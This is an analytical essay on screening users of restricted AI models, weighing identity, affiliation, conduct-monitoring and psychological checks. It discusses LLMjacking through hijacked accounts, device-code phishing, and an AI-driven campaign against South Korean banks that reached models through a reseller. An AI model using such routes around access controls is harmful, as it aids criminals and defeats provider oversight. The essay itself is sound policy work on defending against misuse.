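An identity check verifies the person who opened the account, but someone else may be using it now. In its annual threat report, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike (2026) describes a case of "LLMjacking", where criminals use AI models through other people's accounts. The attackers sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, so only an automatic limit could have stopped them in time.

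OpenAI's physical security keys are a strong defence against stolen passwords, because an attacker would also need the key. They are less reliable when an attacker tricks the user into approving a new device. In "device code" phishing, the victim signs in on the genuine website, perhaps even with the right key, and unknowingly authorises the attacker's session. CrowdStrike found that monthly attempts rose fifteenfold in six months.

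A key can't prevent users from lending their accounts either. A postdoctoral researcher might lend an account to a colleague whose application is still pending, with no bad intention on either side. The colleague would then have access to a dangerous capability without having been checked. The provider could look for a sudden change in working hours, location or subject, and ask the approved user to verify their identity again. Lending also weakens psychological screening, because a scientist's test result provides no information about whoever borrows the account.

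### Researchers without the right institution

Checks on purpose and affiliation favour people at well-known organisations. Independent security researchers often find serious flaws, but they can't apply directly for Daybreak Red. In August 2026 OpenAI described both Blue and Red as open to approved individuals. By November, individuals could apply only for Blue, although OpenAI said some might have Red access as an exception. In OpenAI's August test, the completion rate was 2% with Blue and 95% with Red.

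Feldman and colleagues see little reason for people who don't belong to an institution to use tools that could help design a pandemic agent, just as such people shouldn't handle live pathogens alone. The comparison is fair for the most dangerous tools, since a design is of little use without a laboratory. For people who do have a good reason, Feldman and colleagues propose an institutional sponsor that would vet the person, supervise the work and risk its standing if something went wrong.

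They would treat a refusal to sponsor someone as a further sign of risk, which seems unfair. A university may refuse for reasons that don't suggest the applicant is dangerous: its lawyers may be cautious, it may gain nothing from helping an outsider, or nobody there may have met the applicant.

Researchers in poorer countries face a similar problem even when they belong to an institution. One sign of trustworthiness in the proposal is government research funding with established oversight, specifically American federal funding. A good laboratory in Uganda or Bolivia may have neither such a grant nor an earlier relationship with the AI company. Similar exclusions have happened in banking, where many banks under pressure to avoid penalties closed the accounts of charities and money-transfer firms that served poor countries, because checking them cost more than the business was worth.

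Carter and Butchello treat fair access as a central principle and want providers to publish clear criteria and apply them consistently. Hosted access with close monitoring would make access fairer, because a provider could accept weaker credentials from a user whose work it could see. The provider might also accept a published research record or references from established scientists. Checking these would take more staff time than checking a list of famous universities, but much less than giving every applicant a clinical interview.

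### What the attacks on South Korean banks show

Checks on applicants can't stop people who get around a developer's approval process, and open-weight models are the clearest way to do that. Recent attacks on South Korean banks are less clear evidence of how serious this problem is than they first appear.

In October 2026, CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) reported a campaign that stole data from South Korean financial institutions. Coker's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) describes the findings. The attacker used ARTEX, a free Chinese program that directs an AI model through the steps of a break-in. Security teams use such programs to test their own networks. Shinhan Bank reported a breach affecting 25,000 people, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported one affecting 40,000.

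ARTEX ran mainly on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The attacker also used models from Zhipu, another Chinese company, and xAI's Grok through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It isn't clear how much of the work, if any, Anthropic's own models did. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that the attacker's identity and the full extent of the breaches remain unconfirmed.

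The attacker probably didn't run the model privately, although DeepSeek has published the weights of many of its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), CrowdStrike thought the attacker had likely reached DeepSeek through a company that resells access to AI models. If so, at least one company could have seen the requests and blocked them. The reseller was also a weak point, because a developer that sells through one may know nothing about the end user. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers from reselling or passing on their access for this kind of reason.

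ARTEX is better evidence that developers can't recall what they have released. Its developer stopped publishing the code after learning of the attacks, but by then at least 50 copies and variants were in circulation, including a Korean version (최, 2026, *원본 막아도 복제·변종 50개 확산*). An open-weight model would be just as hard to withdraw.

The attacks don't show that freely available tools are as good as restricted ones. *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's view that the banks' poor defences were part of the problem. South Korea's financial regulator also told companies to look for missing or inadequate access controls. Stealing records from a badly protected system is much easier than shutting down a well-defended power grid, and making a pathogen is harder still. Restricting the best models could still prevent these harder attacks, for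 as long as the free alternatives can't do the same work.

The attacker also carelessly left files on an open server. They showed requests for marketplaces that sold stolen Korean data, and for a CV containing what may have been the attacker's personal details. Anyone monitoring the account would have had strong grounds to suspend it without knowing anything about the user's personality. A psychological test for approved users of a restricted model would have made no difference, since the attacker apparently never needed such a model.

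### The four checks side by side

The table assumes a hosted model and a company that carries out each check competently.

| | Identity | Purpose and affiliation | Conduct | Psychological fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky users it may catch | Known offenders and banned users who return | People with no credible need for the capability | Reckless users, and attackers whose requests don't fit their work | People in a visible crisis, and some who are careless or unstable |
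| Risky users it misses | Attackers with a clean record or someone else's account | Insiders and people with a good cover story | Patient attackers whose requests look like their job | Calm attackers who prepare for the test |
| Evidence | Long use in banking, with little criminal money stopped | Mostly expert opinion | Indirect, from traffic offences and cases such as Tumbler Ridge | Moderate accuracy for ordinary violence, none shown for AI misuse |
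| Typical false positive | Someone with the wrong documents or a listed person's name | An independent or poorer-country researcher | A scientist whose legitimate work resembles an attack | A harmless person with a past illness or unusual answers |
| Intrusion | An identity document and perhaps a selfie | Details of job and project | Continuing review of work, which may be confidential | Questions about health, history and private thoughts |
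| Cost | Minutes per user | Staff time for each application, some of it the institution's | Software plus reviewers for as long as access lasts | Minutes for a questionnaire, hours for a clinical assessment |
| Appeal | Easy, with a valid document | Fairly easy, with a letter or project record | Possible, if the company says which actions caused concern | Hard, because nobody can prove they are harmless |

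Easy appeals matter for safety as well as fairness. When applicants can resolve a doubt by providing a document, the company can be stricter, because most mistaken refusals will last only a few days. A company that relied on personality scores would have to either let thousands of mistaken refusals stand or reverse them based on another interview, which an attacker might also pass.

Conduct checks also have a serious disadvantage, because they find nothing until the person has used the tool, and by then a single answer may have been enough to enable an attack. Identity and purpose checks at the start are cheap protection against the least prepared attackers. For the most dangerous requests, the company could add the two-person rule described earlier.

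### What could psychological screening add for a verified insider?

Psychological screening is most likely to add something with verified insiders like Bruce Ivins. An insider who already works on the pathogen they mean to misuse could keep every request within the approved project and look to reviewers like a hard-working scientist.

A test adds less when other safeguards work well, because they leave fewer attackers for it to find while the number of harmless people it flags hardly changes. Suppose 20,000 verified scientists include two would-be attackers, and monitoring combined with a second approver stops one of them. A test with the generous accuracy assumed earlier (70% sensitivity and 90% specificity) has a 70% chance of flagging the other, but it also flags about 2,000 harmless scientists. That is about 2,860 wrongful refusals for each additional attacker stopped, compared with about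 1,430 in the earlier example, which had no other safeguards.

The test seems likely to be especially poor at finding the attackers that monitoring misses, which makes it less valuable. Someone disciplined enough to hide an attack inside months of ordinary work would probably also pass a questionnaire.

The insider's employer is better placed than an AI company to use psychological information, and could assess only the few people who do the most dangerous work. If a laboratory gave 20 such people the same test, it would wrongly flag about two, few enough to investigate each case properly.
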